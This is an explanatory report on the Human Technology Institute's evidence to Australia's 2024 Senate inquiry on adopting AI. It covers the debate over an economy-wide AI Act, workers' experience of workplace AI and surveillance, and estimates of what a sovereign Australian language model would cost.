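# The Human Technology Institute's evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry on adopting artificial intelligence

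## What was the inquiry, and what evidence did the institute give?

The Australian Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence spent eight months of 2024 gathering evidence on what the spread of AI would mean for Australia. In November it recommended, among other things, a new law to regulate high-risk uses of AI. The witnesses included three directors of the Human Technology Institute (HTI), a research and policy institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). HTI's evidence consisted of one written submission, one appearance at a hearing and one written answer to a senator's question.

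### The committee and its powers

A select committee is a temporary group of senators the Senate sets up for one inquiry. Its members can invite submissions, question witnesses in public and request further written answers, known as answers to "questions on notice". They can't pass a law, and the government doesn't have to follow their recommendations. The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence's *Introduction and background* (2024) reproduces the resolution of 26 March 2024, in which the Senate asked the committee only "to inquire into and report on" the opportunities and impacts of AI.

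When senators asked Amazon whether it trained its models on material from Prime Video, Kindle and Audible, the company replied that it did not disclose specific sources of training data. The committee complained about this reply and similar ones from Google and Meta in *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, the second chapter of its final report.

The resolution gave the committee seven matters to consider:

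- recent trends and opportunities in AI, particularly generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code);
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error;
- what other countries were doing to reduce AI risks;
- ways to adopt AI that would benefit citizens, the environment or the economy;
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- threats from generative AI to democracy and trust in institutions;
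- the environmental impacts of AI.

Neither workers nor an AI statute appears on that list by name, but the committee gave both a good deal of attention, and HTI commented on both.

The committee had six full members, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Members* page. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party chaired it, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. Fatima Payman held Labor's second seat until 4 July 2024, followed by Lisa Darmanin. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds came from the opposition Coalition, and David Pocock was an independent. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, took part without being a full member.

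Labor had the chair but only two of the six seats, and the committee was not unanimous. The two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* collected evidence from submitters who doubted the need for a new AI Act. The Greens and Pocock each attached further comments.

HTI's contribution was a small part of the evidence the inquiry received. There were 245 numbered submissions, the last of them confidential, from government departments, unions, universities, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and many private individuals. The committee held six days of hearings, five in Canberra and one in Sydney, and received 59 sets of answers to its follow-up questions.

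### What the government was doing meanwhile

The government had started its own work on AI law well before the Senate set up the committee. In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which asked for views on gaps in existing law and how to fill them. It drew 510 submissions, including one the Human Technology Institute sent in August, also titled *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023).

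In its interim response in January 2024, the government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it happened. It chose a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for riskier uses and little interference with the rest. It had not decided whether to impose those duties by changing existing regulations or by passing new laws specific to AI, as iTnews reported in *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. Among submitters, industry groups mostly wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones.

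In February the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced a temporary AI Expert Group to advise on testing, transparency and accountability. It had 12 members, according to the trade publication FST, and was to run until 30 June 2024. Its tasks included defining "high risk" and developing options for binding rules, so its work overlapped with HTI's evidence to the Senate in both time and subject. The committee's account of the group does not name its members, and its witness list identifies Santow and Davis only by their HTI posts, so those pages do not show whether either man was also advising the government.

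When the Senate inquiry began in March, the government's process was already nine months old. The two ran side by side until September 2024, when the department published *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, usually known as the proposals paper. The committee's report was due on 19 September, but on 17 September the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the committee could look at whether generative AI had affected the US presidential election.

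The committee published an interim report on AI and elections in October 2024, with five recommendations. The committee's own chapter dates the report to October 2023, five months before the committee existed, but the Australian Government (2026) gives the right year in its formal response. The final report followed in November 2024 and, as AAP reported in *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*, contained 13 recommendations. The government tabled its response on 1 April 2026.

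### High-risk AI and the three legal options

The committee framed its main recommendation in the terms of the government's September 2024 proposals paper. In that paper, the government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails", which were binding duties on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that use them. The duties covered testing a system before and during use, being open about how it was made and where it was in use, and taking responsibility for managing its risks. They would apply only to high-risk AI, meaning uses likely enough to cause serious harm to justify special legal duties.

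Exactly where that line should fall was still an open question. Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and managers interview only the top twenty. A bad ranking wouldn't physically hurt anyone, but if the software has picked up a bias against women or older people, thousands of applicants may lose a chance at a job without ever learning why. Universities Australia explained in its submission to the inquiry that the EU's AI Act treats this kind of software as high-risk.

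The department asked whether Australia should define high-risk AI by a list or by principles. With a list, the supermarket could simply check whether recruitment was included, but the list would miss any harmful use that the drafters had not thought of. Principles would cover more cases but leave more room for doubt, because the supermarket would have to judge for itself how badly the tool could affect people. The department also asked what to do about general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The same model can draft a shopping list or rank those CVs, and its developer may not know which use a customer has in mind.

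Then there was the question of which statute should contain the duties. The proposals paper set out three options.

Option 1 was to amend existing laws sector by sector. For hiring, Parliament would write the guardrails into each statute that already applies to it, such as discrimination, employment and privacy law. The supermarket's duty to test the software for bias might then be in one Act and its duty to tell applicants about it in another. If a real estate agent later used the same software to rank would-be tenants, those amendments might not cover the agent, and the laws on renting would need amending as well.

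Under Option 2, Parliament would pass a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend existing statutes to adopt those common definitions. The supermarket and the real estate agent would work from the same wording but still answer to different Acts, and there could still be a gap in any area of law that Parliament had not yet amended.

Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy. Its duties would apply directly to the software company, the supermarket and the real estate agent, because each was developing or using a high-risk system, whatever its industry. Parliament could still amend older statutes where necessary. The obvious drawback was duplication, since the supermarket would have to comply with the AI Act as well as the discrimination and employment laws that already bound it.

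One argument for acting, whichever option the government chose, was that many existing laws assume a human makes the decision. A rejected applicant who wants to complain about the supermarket has to show what happened, which is hard when the reasons are in software that neither the applicant nor the store manager can inspect. The government had used nearly the same example, about job applications and "black box" systems, in its interim response.

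### The institute and its people

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) had made AI law one of its main subjects before the inquiry began. In a description of its programme on the future of AI regulation in Australia, HTI complained that discussion had focused on the ethics of AI and neglected the more basic question of what the law requires. It planned to look for gaps in Australian law and propose reforms, with advice from an expert reference group drawn from civil society, industry, government and universities. HTI called the analysis independent, but the description names no funder.

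HTI worked with the polling firm Essential Research on *Invisible bystanders* (2024), a study of nurses, retail workers and public servants that was published in the same month HTI appeared before the committee. HTI and the corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), jointly advertised a symposium on AI regulation for 21 May 2024, the day of the Sydney hearing. ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, also gave evidence at that hearing, and provided the committee with his opening remarks from the symposium and a speech he had given at an HTI event in January.

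Edward Santow, HTI's director of policy and governance, had been involved in debates about AI and human rights for several years before the inquiry. He was previously Human Rights Commissioner at the Australian Human Rights Commission. During his term, the commission consulted on human rights and technology, including how to keep AI-assisted decisions accountable and whether to create an AI Safety Commissioner, according to an event notice for RIAA's *Consultation on Human Rights and Technology*.

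Nicholas Davis was HTI's director of strategy and operations. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the fourth chapter of the committee's report, also introduces him as Industry Professor of Emerging Technology at UTS and co-director of HTI.

### What HTI gave the committee

The written submission is number 69 in the Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, listed under "Professor Edward Santow, Human Technology Institute, UTS".

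HTI gave oral evidence on 21 May 2024 at the Grace Hotel in Sydney. The witness list in the full report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), includes three people from HTI that day: Santow; Davis, whom the committee quoted on workers; and Sally Cripps, the institute's director of technology. It lists nobody from HTI for the other five hearing days.

The third item was Davis's written answer to a question Pocock asked at that hearing about the cost of sovereign foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that a country builds and controls itself. The committee received the answer, which runs to at least 16 pages, on 26 June 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* page. *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the third chapter of the committee's report, cites it in nine of its 60 footnotes.

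Several other items could be mistaken for HTI evidence. Submission 62 came from the UTS Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology, but two footnotes in the third chapter of the committee's report credit it to the University of Sydney, a different university. Jie Lu, who also gave evidence on 21 May, directs the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, another UTS body. Longo's speeches were ASIC's evidence, though he had delivered one of them at an HTI event.

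HTI made separate submissions to the industry department, replying to the 2023 discussion paper and later to the 2024 proposals paper. The institute lists both replies on its website under *Our recent policy submissions*, but the list leaves out Submission 69.

Davis's written answer, the latest dated item of the three, reached the committee more than two months before the department published its proposals paper. Parliament's list doesn't date Submission 69, though it comes early in the numbering. The broad choice between amending old laws and writing a new one had been public since January, so HTI could take a position on that. The three options had not yet been published, so any match between HTI's evidence to the Senate and "Option 3" has to rest on the substance of what Santow and Davis argued.

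## What did the institute say about an AI law for the whole economy?

Neither the text of Submission 69 nor the Committee Hansard for 21 May 2024 was available, so this report cannot include what Santow and Davis recommended to the senators on AI law, or why. The committee's chapter on regulation quotes neither of them. HTI set out its views before and after the hearing, in documents dated August 2023, October 2024 and September 2025, but these may differ from what its witnesses told the committee.

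### The plan of August 2023

HTI set out its broadest plan for AI law more than seven months before the Senate committee was formed. In *Department of Industry, Science and Resources Discussion Paper*, Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) answered the government's first consultation with six recommendations. They started from the premise that Australian law is mostly "technology-neutral", meaning it applies to what a company does, whatever tools it uses.

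One of the institute's examples was the hotel-booking site Trivago. The company told customers it would help them find the cheapest rates, but its algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. Ordinary consumer law was enough for the Federal Court to find in 2020 that Trivago had misled its customers, who had overpaid by A$38 million. The company later had to pay A$44.7 million in penalties.

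HTI didn't think existing law was enough everywhere. It wanted the government to proceed in four steps:

1. Work out how existing technology-neutral laws apply to AI.
2. Fill any gaps, generally with more technology-neutral law.
3. Where the law is adequate but nobody is applying it effectively, take that up with the regulators and courts.
4. Write rules specifically for a technology only where neutral law is inadequate or inappropriate.

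Under this approach, if a supermarket used software to rank job applicants, the government would begin with discrimination, privacy and employment law. If rejected applicants couldn't find out why they had missed out, Parliament might require all employers to explain their decisions, including those whose managers read every CV themselves. The government would consider a special rule for recruitment software only after these steps.

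HTI thought facial recognition had already reached that last step. In 2022 it published a model law that would require anyone developing or using the technology to assess its risks first. High-risk uses would be illegal, except for some policing and research, and uses that a regulator considered justified under human rights law. One such use might be a tool that helps blind people "read" the emotions of those around them.

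### The six recommendations

HTI first asked for a national AI regulatory strategy to coordinate federal departments and align federal, state and territory rules. Legal duties would increase with risk, meaning the likely effect on rights the law already protects and on Australia's democratic system. Davis and colleagues compared an unwanted soft-drink advertisement with racial discrimination against someone applying for a home loan. The discrimination is far more severe, so even a modest chance of it deserves attention. Responsibility would fall on whichever organisation had the knowledge and influence to control the risk, although HTI admitted that this is hard to apply when several developers have worked on the same model.

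The second recommendation was a stocktake of reforms that earlier reviews had proposed. The competition regulator, the Australian Human Rights Commission and the Attorney-General's Department had all published relevant reports, and the government had not formally responded to most of the proposals. HTI wanted the government to start with these, and suggested that an independent expert body "such as HTI" could do the stocktake.

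HTI wanted officials to do a legal gap analysis next. They would start with areas of serious potential harm and public concern, and check whether existing law dealt with these, rather than review the whole statute book. Gaps could include missing laws, regulators without the power to demand information about how an AI system works, and penalties too small to deter a company that could now break the law on a much larger scale.

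The fourth proposal was for an AI Commissioner, an independent office that would advise government, regulators and business, watch for new risks and consult outside experts. HTI listed only advisory functions and did not mention investigating or fining companies. The Human Rights Commission had recommended almost the same office in 2021, and Davis and colleagues disclosed that two of them had been responsible for that recommendation.

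HTI's fifth recommendation was that the federal government work with industry to develop an assurance framework for private companies, a set process for checking an AI project and giving outsiders evidence that someone was managing its risks. New South Wales already required its own agencies to use a similar framework. Agencies assessed their AI projects themselves, but a review committee also examined any project worth more than A$5 million or paid for from a particular state fund. HTI was reviewing the NSW framework at the time and helping several businesses develop their own assurance processes, so it had both experience with the idea and some stake in it.

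Last came an Australian AI Act, and it was a fairly thin one. HTI did not want a single statute containing every legal duty on AI, and it advised against copying the structure or wording of the EU's draft AI Act, although it wanted Australians to have an equivalent level of protection. The Act would have four jobs:

- carrying reforms from the earlier reviews, including amendments to other statutes;
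- defining key terms, such as what counts as "reasons" when AI has informed a decision;
- establishing the AI Commissioner and protecting its independence;
- letting the industry minister make rules, including the assurance framework, without going back to Parliament for each update.

Most regulation of AI would therefore come from existing law. HTI listed the Act last but gave no timetable. The list can't have been a strict sequence, since the Commissioner would need a statute to have statutory independence. HTI's proposal was closest to what the government a year later called Option 2, the framework law. The minister's rules could have gone further and put some duties directly on companies in every industry, as Option 3 would.

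On 21 August 2023, Santow (2023) sent the submission to a South Australian parliamentary inquiry on AI, along with the model law on facial recognition. Santow took no new position in the covering letter. The letter came only 12 days after the original submission, so it is too early to show whether HTI still held the same views when the Senate inquiry began in 2024. HTI had warned in the submission that it didn't yet have a settled view on some questions.

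### Would existing laws have been enough?

Several organisations told the Senate committee that Australia might not need an AI Act, according to the second chapter of the committee's report. SBS, a public broadcaster, said standalone legislation like the EU's was "not necessarily required" because relevant laws already existed, and that doing without it would avoid duplication. The Financial Services Council made a similar point about red tape in industries that already had their own rules. DIGI, a digital industry association, wanted the government to consider clarifying and strengthening existing frameworks before enacting AI-specific laws. The Governance Institute of Australia named some of the relevant existing laws, including the Corporations Act, the Privacy Act and the Australian Consumer Law.

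Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, set out this view most fully the day before HTI appeared. She told the committee that discrimination law already covers new technology and that its general principles don't change. She said the government should adapt existing laws where it could, then identify any gaps or new issues that needed specific regulation.

That is very close to HTI's four steps. HTI also agreed with DIGI that the first job was to see what current law could do, and the Trivago case supports both arguments equally well. The Human Rights Law Centre took the other side, recommending a model similar to the EU Act, which HTI had specifically advised against copying.

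HTI disagreed with Finlay and the industry groups about what problems would remain once the government had repaired the old laws. Some problems occur in every sector. If Parliament defines "reasons" one way in employment law and later another way in tenancy law, a supermarket and a real estate agent could owe different explanations for decisions made with the same software. A gap analysis that examined the statutes one at a time could easily miss this, because each might be adequate on its own. HTI proposed defining such terms once to avoid the inconsistency.

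This is a reasonable argument for a short Act, though HTI made it slightly early by its own method. In August 2023 it recommended the Act and the gap analysis in the same document, before anyone had worked out how much the Act needed to contain. Its own project on gaps in AI law had begun only that April. SBS or DIGI could fairly have asked why Parliament shouldn't wait for the results.

The government's September 2024 proposals paper found that some laws assume a human decision-maker, and that uncertainty over remedies could leave people with rights they couldn't enforce. These findings weaken the claim that current law is sufficient, but they don't settle whether to fix it with a single Act or many amendments to existing laws.

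The committee supported a new Act for the whole economy, in line with Option 3. It worried that rights would "fall through the cracks" if Parliament dealt with one area of law at a time, and that lawmakers would have to keep updating many separate statutes as the technology changed. It accepted that an Act could duplicate existing duties but thought the benefits would outweigh this.

The committee also said that arguments for adapting existing laws came "particularly from the big tech companies" that develop general-purpose models. That's a slightly odd description of the evidence in its own chapter, where the argument comes from a public broadcaster, three industry or governance bodies and the Human Rights Commissioner. Finlay can't have been defending a tech company's interests. Five months after she testified, her own organisation, the Australian Human Rights Commission, argued for an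 Australian AI Act in its submission *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024). That position is compatible with her testimony, which left room for specific regulation wherever existing law fell short.

### The response to the guardrails proposal

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) responded to the government's three options on 4 October 2024. It expressed no view on whether the government had the right overall mix of technology-neutral and AI-specific reform, but assumed that the government meant to go ahead and suggested ways to improve the plan. HTI thought either Option 2 or Option 3 would be suitable if carefully drafted. It did not say the same of Option 1, the sector-by-sector approach.

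HTI was less guarded in public. Six days later, it wrote in a short summary of the response that the path toward AI reform "must be taken" (Human Technology Institute, 2024).

Santow wrote the response with three others, and HTI disclosed in it that he belonged to the government's temporary AI Expert Group. The group had worked on the same questions HTI was commenting on. Its term ran to the end of June, so Santow appears to have been advising the government when he gave evidence to the senators in May. HTI was therefore not a complete outsider when it supported the guardrails, though this doesn't make its advice wrong.

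Most of the response concerned how the law should work, whichever option the government chose. HTI wanted Parliament to define high-risk AI through factors that a company would weigh together. These included the system's likely effect on human rights, health, safety and finances, any legal effect on individuals, the possible public benefits, and the severity and likelihood of each effect. For human rights, HTI pointed to the list in a 2011 federal Act on parliamentary scrutiny, so that Parliament wouldn't need to invent a new idea of harm whose meaning companies would have to guess.

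The supermarket could use those factors to assess its CV software. Biased rankings would involve the right to equality and could affect many people, so the software would probably count as high-risk. If the company wasn't sure, it could ask an independent authority to review its assessment. The review would remove some of the doubt that comes with using principles instead of a fixed list.

HTI also proposed a "rebuttable presumption" that whoever is responsible for a decision made using AI is legally liable for its impact. The supermarket would be presumed liable for a discriminatory ranking unless it could show why it shouldn't be, and blaming the software company would not be enough. A "piggy-back" provision, based on a section of Victoria's human rights charter, would let people who already had grounds to sue, such as an applicant with a discrimination claim, also rely on a breach of the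 guardrails.

Companies would have to take "reasonable steps" to comply, and those that could show they had complied might get preference in government contracts and somewhat less legal liability. HTI opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies. It also suggested adding two guardrails, one on consulting the people a system affects and one on planning how to shut down a high-risk system safely.

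### The exchange with the Productivity Commission

By September 2025 HTI was defending the guardrails to a more sceptical audience, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy. The commission had been optimistic about AI for some time, and had predicted a substantial impact on productivity in its own submission to the Senate inquiry. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told the same inquiry that the commission had recommended against regulating AI more strictly than other countries, or inconsistently with them.

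In 2025 the Productivity Commission published an interim report on data and digital technology. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, supported the commission's preferred approach, which they described as proportionate and based on risks and outcomes. But they criticised the commission for estimating the gains from AI, at A$116 billion over ten years, without a comparable estimate of the costs. They thought it treated speculative benefits generously and was more doubtful about harms, including some that people were already experiencing.

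HTI's figures on harm varied in quality. It suggested that AI might be adding around A$500 million a year to scam losses, apparently by applying a rise of more than 25% in early 2025 to annual losses of about A$2 billion. That method works only if AI caused the whole increase and the increase lasts. Scam losses had fallen from A$2.7 billion in 2023 to a little over A$2 billion in 2024, while AI tools were spreading.

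HTI's other main example was Robodebt, the automated scheme the government used to raise debts against welfare recipients. It was meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years but led to A$2.4 billion in payouts. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that it ran on a fairly crude algorithm and wasn't AI. Robodebt shows how expensive bad automation can be, but a law that applied only to "AI" might not have covered it. If anything, the example supports HTI's preference for technology-neutral rules. HTI separately urged the government to develop a framework for its own automated decisions.

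Evidence from the tax office was more directly relevant. The Australian National Audit Office had found 43 AI models in use there, 74% of them without a completed data ethics assessment. This suggests that a large public agency can adopt AI models faster than it checks them, which is the sort of lapse that mandatory testing and record-keeping should catch. The finding doesn't prove that any of those models harmed a taxpayer.

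HTI again recommended a quick analysis of gaps in the law, limited to the areas of greatest risk. This time it said explicitly that the analysis should run in parallel with the work on mandatory guardrails. It also no longer treated Options 2 and 3 as equally suitable. It said the guardrails should be set out in framework legislation, with default definitions and rules for high-risk AI across the economy. Other statutes could depart from those defaults where there was good reason.

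The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) said those departures were meant to avoid unnecessary duplication, which had worried SBS. If employment law already required the supermarket to test its recruitment software, Parliament could let that duty replace the default one. Tenancy law has no such duty, so the real estate agent would still have to follow the default. The risk is that every industry will ask for its own departure, and that Parliament will grant enough of them to bring back the patchwork.

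Davis and colleagues also rejected the idea that Australia could just be a "regulation taker" that follows rules made elsewhere. The United States and the EU were moving in different directions, so Australians couldn't rely on either one's protections. In March 2026, the Australian Government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. HTI had been saying much the same since 2023, but it also wanted a framework Act that built on those laws.

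## What did the institute say about generative AI and workers?

Nicholas Davis told the senators on 21 May 2024 that workers were "invisible bystanders" in Australia's conversation about AI. He said that technology companies were promising the biggest productivity gains in decades, but that nobody was consulting the people who would have to use the tools. The Parliament of Australia quotes the passage in its chapter on industry and workers.

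Davis thought workers should adapt the technology to their own work, so that everyone gets the best out of it. He thought they should also help set up monitoring that shows when AI might hurt someone, in time to prevent it.

A nurse in HTI's research described a neonatal intensive care unit that used facial recognition to confirm each baby's identity before staff gave medication. The system kept reporting that the face didn't match, so nurses had to override it repeatedly. This made extra work and, as the nurse pointed out, a safety check is useless if staff ignore all its alerts. The nurses were well placed to tell the hospital that the tool struggled with newborns. They also knew that staff might one day override a correct warning.

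### The study of nurses, retail workers and public servants

That case comes from *Invisible bystanders*, the study behind Davis's testimony. The Human Technology Institute commissioned it as part of a programme on how companies govern AI, and published it in May 2024. Essential Research did the fieldwork in three stages, beginning in December 2023.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people, four from each industry, split between union representatives and workers. They then recruited 82 workers for online discussion boards that ran for about two weeks: 29 nurses, 28 federal public servants and 25 retail workers. After every shift, participants wrote down any AI or automation they had come across and what would have happened without it. Finally, 39 of the 82 joined 90-minute video discussions.

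Most participants knew AI from private life, through ChatGPT and smart home devices for example, and hadn't thought much about its use at work. They generally felt that employers brought in new systems without involving them. One retail worker said big supermarket chains just tell staff they will be using something new from Monday. Some workplaces did ask for feedback, but workers tended to see this as a formality, and one public servant said management consulted staff only after it had decided. Training mostly consisted of online videos on how to use a system, with little on how it produced its results. A few participants, mainly nurses, had received thorough training in person.

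The workers were open to some uses of the technology. Nurses liked software that flagged patients at risk of sepsis. One public servant was happy for a chatbot to give out the code that links a Medicare account to the government's online portal, but wanted a human to handle anything that affected people's payments and livelihoods. Nurses and public servants mostly thought their own jobs were safe and that administrative or junior staff were more at risk. Retail workers were more worried about losing their jobs.

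HTI drew four policy ideas from this, which it offered for further exploration:

- AI workers' councils in each industry, where staff could negotiate over new technology;
- a duty on employers to take all reasonable steps to avoid harm, similar to the one in work health and safety law;
- limits on how and why employers keep workers under ongoing surveillance;
- staffing guarantees, such as nurse-to-patient ratios, so that employers use technology to improve work and not to replace workers.

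Many participants assumed at first that health and safety law didn't apply to AI, but most came to think that it should. One retail interviewee believed that the law already applied, including its requirement to consult staff about new forms of work, and that businesses weren't fully complying with it. If so, enforcing the existing law would be part of the remedy.

### How far the study supports the testimony

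The study is good evidence of how these workers saw AI and why. The diaries recorded details, like the alerts in the neonatal unit, that a short questionnaire would probably have missed, but they can't show how common any of these problems are. The Human Technology Institute notes that nursing, retail and the public service together employ over a quarter of Australian workers, but that doesn't make the 82 participants representative of those workers. The researchers also chose people for the video discussions whose earlier comments had been particularly interesting, which is a sensible way to get a good conversation but a poor way to find out what the typical worker thinks.

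Taking part in the research also made participants more concerned about AI, which Essential Research defined broadly for them and illustrated with examples and scenarios. The findings therefore describe people who had spent two weeks thinking about AI at work, which most workers haven't done. Public servants were more worried than other participants from the start because of Robodebt.

Participants were also quite confused about what counted as AI, naming swipe cards, barcode scanners and Microsoft Teams. A House of Representatives committee later quoted one nurse's complaint about consultation when discussing AI, automated decisions and surveillance in the Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges*. The nurse's first example in the original complaint was electronic medical records, which may not involve AI. Some of what HTI heard was about how employers introduce new technology in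 general.

Davis told senators that workers "are not consulted", which went a little further than HTI's research supported. HTI had interviewed workers and union representatives but no employers, and some of those workers had been consulted but thought the consultation was worthless. That is also a problem, but a law that only required employers to consult wouldn't solve it.

### Other evidence on consultation and jobs

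The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) had data suggesting that consultation helps. It told the committee that, among workplaces using AI, those with works councils, union representation or health and safety structures were less likely to have certain hazards, including heavy loads, painful positions, loud noise, fumes and long hours. Workplaces that had consulted staff were also more likely to report a positive impact from AI.

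This fits Davis's argument but doesn't prove it. A factory with an active safety committee was probably safer than others before it bought any AI. And the hazards are mostly physical, whereas HTI's participants worried about false alarms, surveillance and who would take the blame for a machine's mistake.

The Victorian Trades Hall Council, a state union body, gave two examples. Swedish mining companies had involved workers in automation, which the council credited with safer workplaces, protected jobs and more efficient production. Some British manufacturers had rushed, overestimated what AI could do, laid people off and then rehired them a few months later. Because a union body chose both examples, they are unlikely to be a fair sample.

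In UTS's *Workers are invisible bystanders in the adoption of AI*, Davis used the term "so-so automation" for automation that displaces employees without raising productivity. The British case is close to this. Davis expected more such automation if companies kept ignoring their workers. HTI's study didn't measure productivity or count job losses, so that prediction relies heavily on the work of economists the university cited alongside it.

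The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) was more optimistic. It cited International Labour Organization figures that AI could fully automate only 2.3% of the world's jobs but could help with 13%.

All of that is consistent with HTI's evidence. A nurse whose monitoring equipment keeps raising false alarms still has a job, and the ILO could well count it as one that AI has boosted. HTI and ACCI disagree over ACCI's next claim, that complementing workers will improve job quality and work intensity. HTI heard about self-checkouts that left shop staff to deal with angry customers, and about rostering apps that gave a shift to whoever tapped first, so workers were constantly checking their phones. These workers kept their jobs, but the jobs had become worse in some ways. It might have helped if employers had asked them before choosing the app.

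ACCI's figure for full automation described what AI could do when the chamber wrote to the committee, and the technology has become far more capable since. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025) still estimated more augmentation than automation, but it assessed which jobs are exposed to generative AI rather than what employers have done with it.

### From workers' complaints to company advice

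HTI's next publications on workers were aimed at employers. In *Disconnected AI* (March 2025), HTI told corporate leaders that many workers didn't trust organisations to use AI in their interests, and that companies were missing out on significant value by not engaging with workers. The paper drew partly on the 2024 study, quoting a public servant who had taken part.

A practical guide by Meredith Caldwell, Niels Wouters, Llewellyn Spink and Davis followed in June. The Human Technology Institute (2025) recommended involving workers at every stage of an AI project, using methods such as in-depth interviews about how AI was affecting their daily work. According to Information Age's *How to engage workers in the AI revolution*, the guide cited other research that organisations investing effectively in AI earn an average of $3.50 for every dollar. That figure is less impressive than it sounds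 because it excludes organisations whose investments failed.

The Human Technology Institute (2025) argued that Australia must legislate to protect workers from harmful monitoring, because AI was leading to new surveillance tools that could seriously harm them. Most participants in the 2024 study had been deeply uncomfortable with being watched at work. One nurse liked the idea of a system for spotting burnout but expected the hospital to use it to cut staff. Another participant worried that employers could see who was meeting union representatives. Retail workers were slightly more likely to see a benefit, because cameras might deter theft and abusive customers.

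The Senate committee heard similar concerns from the Victorian Trades Hall Council, which described employers logging keystrokes, reading email and tracking output in real time. France's privacy regulator had fined Amazon €32 million for excessively intrusive monitoring of warehouse workers. Amazon told the committee that it didn't use that technology in Australia and would support "reasonable limits" on surveillance.

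### The case for certainty

HTI moved further into economics in September 2025, in a joint report with the e61 Institute, an economic research body run by Michael Brennan, a former chair of the Productivity Commission. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, set out five ways in which AI could raise productivity:

1. It helps workers do their existing tasks better.
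2. It takes over some tasks completely.
3. Firms reorganise themselves around it.
4. Firms that use it well grow at the expense of those that don't.
5. It helps people come up with new ideas.

The list runs roughly from the most certain to the most speculative. All five require companies to spend money they can't easily recover on equipment, training and new ways of working. A company that doesn't know what the law will require in three years has good reason to wait, so Brennan and colleagues wanted the government to settle on an approach and stick to it.

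The report compared three approaches to regulation and preferred the technology-neutral one, which HTI had recommended since 2023. A deliberately permissive approach might speed up adoption at first, but a scandal could force the government to introduce new rules suddenly. The states might also act before then, as New South Wales and Victoria were already reforming their workplace surveillance laws. Detailed AI-specific rules like the EU's would be clear at first but could become outdated quickly.

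The economic argument is plausible, but most of the evidence for it concerns earlier kinds of uncertainty rather than AI. Studies had linked unpredictable policy to lower investment and hiring, and Brennan and colleagues inferred that it would affect AI too. The report was also less supportive of AI-specific law than HTI's submission to the Productivity Commission that month, which called for guardrails in a framework Act. HTI evidently saw no contradiction, as it gave both documents to another parliamentary inquiry on the same day, according to the Parliament of Australia.

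Brennan and colleagues acknowledged that a small group could capture the extra income from productivity growth, or that displaced workers could be left behind. Some research suggests consumers receive most of the benefit through cheaper and better products, while other research finds that who benefits has depended on workers' bargaining power. In UTS's *Australia needs regulatory certainty for artificial intelligence* (2025), Edward Santow said the gains should be shared fairly and not just flow to big technology companies overseas.

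### What would an Australian model cost?

Australia could keep more of the money at home by building its own AI. InnovationAus reported that Davis described three options to senators at the May 2024 hearing. Australia could use the leading American models and accept limits on what it knew about them and their data. It could use open-source models and accept weaker performance. Or it could develop its own large language model with Australian data and experts.

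Senator David Pocock asked Davis about the cost of an Australian model. The Parliament of Australia drew on the written answer for definitions, benefits and policy advice, but took all its cost figures from CSIRO, the national science agency.

CSIRO began by saying that an Nvidia H100, then a leading AI chip, cost A$40,000 to A$50,000, and that a server containing eight of them cost about A$450,000. OpenAI was estimated to have trained its recent models on about 10,000 chips, or 1,250 servers. The servers would cost A$563 million, and other costs could take the total close to A$1 billion.

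The cheaper option was to fine-tune someone else's trained model, which means adjusting it with Australian data. CSIRO estimated that 50 servers would be enough, at a total cost of about A$100 million. InnovationAus, reporting on the hearing, gave the same figure as the computing cost of a "sovereign AI capability" and attributed it only to "experts".

These estimates were rough. Fifty servers at A$450,000 each come to A$22.5 million, so other costs must make up more than three-quarters of the A$100 million estimate for fine-tuning, compared with less than half of the larger estimate. If the proportions were the same as in the larger estimate, fine-tuning would have cost about A$40 million. The committee didn't explain the difference. Both estimates are based on Australia buying the machines, which it could reuse for later models.

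Davis distinguished three meanings of "sovereign": a system that a government controls for its own secure use; one trained or adapted to reflect national data, languages and values; and one that a country trains from scratch so that it knows exactly what went in. A fine-tuned model running on government servers could meet the first two definitions, so Australia would need to spend anything close to A$1 billion only if it wanted the third.

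Davis thought the most important benefits would be skilled jobs, innovation and knowledge of how to build and use such models. An Australian model might also protect data better, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and increase trust in AI. But he advised against a "moonshot-style effort" and asked the government to commission independent experts to assess whether building one was desirable or feasible. Anton van den Hengel of the University of Adelaide, who was keener on the idea, told senators that the main reason to build one was to create the infrastructure for an AI industry, and that the model itself was a secondary benefit.

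### The argument in late 2026

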